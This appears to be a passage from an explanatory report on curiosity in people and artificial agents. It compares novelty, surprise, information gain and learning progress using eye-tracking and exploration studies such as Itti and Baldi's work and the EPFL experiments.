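The participants' preference for novelty is no reason to build it into an artificial agent. A computer can easily store 174 sets of counts, so it doesn't need the shortcut. In the simulations, the agents that sought information gain found the first prize fastest and then lost interest in the random images. Even if people had turned out to use information gain, that alone would not be a reason to choose it for a machine, because human curiosity is constrained by memory and serves many purposes besides learning.

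### Where people look on a screen

Itti and Baldi studied eye movements, a much faster kind of exploration. They define "surprise" as a change in belief, which makes it a form of information gain, whereas in the EPFL study the word means improbability.

Eight people watched some of 50 video clips of crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television broadcasts, which lasted over 25 minutes in total. A camera tracked each viewer's right eye. The analysis used four viewers per clip and 10,192 saccades, which are quick jumps of the eye from one place to another.

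A computer program then gave every place on the screen a score under each of six measures. Three used only the current frame: variation in brightness, density of edges, and Shannon entropy within patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The other three responded to change: motion, "saliency" (how much a place stands out as an outlier) and surprise. To calculate surprise, the program passed each patch through 72 detectors for features such as colour and movement, and measured how much the latest data changed the probabilities it assigned to simple models of the patch. Itti and Baldi compared the scores at the places where saccades landed with those at random places. The larger the difference between the two distributions, the better the measure predicted gaze.

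Surprise best predicted where people looked, about 20% better than saliency and 60% better than entropy. Of all saccades, 72% landed on places with above-average surprise, rising to 84% for places that all four viewers looked at. In Baldi and Itti (2010), where chance scores 0.5, surprise scored 0.7, a simpler measure based on contrast scored 0.6, and the gaze of other viewers scored 0.8, so surprise achieved about two thirds of the improvement over chance that other people's gaze did.

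The 60% lead over entropy is only limited evidence about Shannon-KSA, because the two involve different kinds of entropy. Shannon-KSA seeks entropy in its predictions, while this measure is the entropy of pixels within a single frame. A still photograph of gravel could score highly on it even though every frame is the same. Saliency is a closer competitor to surprise because it responds to unusual events, and surprise's lead over it was smaller.

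Itti and Baldi also discuss television static, an example that *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls the "snow-screen paradox". They say that static greatly surprises a viewer when it first appears, but not for long. They also say that a shower of randomly coloured pixels keeps all of their program's feature detectors active but quickly becomes unsurprising to it. Their experiment on people did not measure how long a viewer looks at static, because the clips were ordinary scenes and broadcasts.

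### Reasons the two results may differ

Each click showed the EPFL participants a recognisable picture, so they were not watching static either. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their random region to endless scrolling on social media and to switching between television channels, which resembles the remote-control experiment with artificial agents. Itti and Baldi's program tracks only low-level features of patches, but it would probably also assign high surprise to a sudden change of the whole picture. A person who ignores static could still keep changing channels.

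The viewers moved their eyes more than once a second during clips that lasted about half a minute, and a glance at the wrong place had almost no consequences. The participants at EPFL made deliberate choices over five rounds and could remember what they had found in earlier ones. A measure that predicts where people look next may therefore not predict whether they return to a place ten minutes later.

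Beliefs about rewards may matter most. Itti and Baldi's viewers had no prize to look for, while the EPFL participants knew that better prizes existed but not where. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), which reports an earlier experiment by the EPFL group, also found that novelty explained people's choices best, in a network without a random region. It notes that visiting unfamiliar places is a natural way to look for a hidden reward, but that people who had to draw the most accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty.

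Learning plays a larger role in experiments without prizes. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let 382 people choose freely among four guessing games for 250 trials. In each game, people guessed which food a cartoon monster liked and then saw the answer. The researchers concluded that people track their own learning progress. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, gave minimal instructions and no external rewards, and varied how noisy and how changeable the stimuli were. They found that both learning progress and novelty contributed to exploration.

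Dubey and Griffiths (2019), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, offer a way to explain such differences by treating curiosity as a means of making one's knowledge as useful as possible. Depending on how the environment works, this can favour either highly or moderately uncertain things, and their experiments confirmed that people's preferences shift accordingly. If they are right, no single measure describes human curiosity in every setting, and the EPFL result applies mainly to people searching an unfamiliar place for a reward they believe is there.
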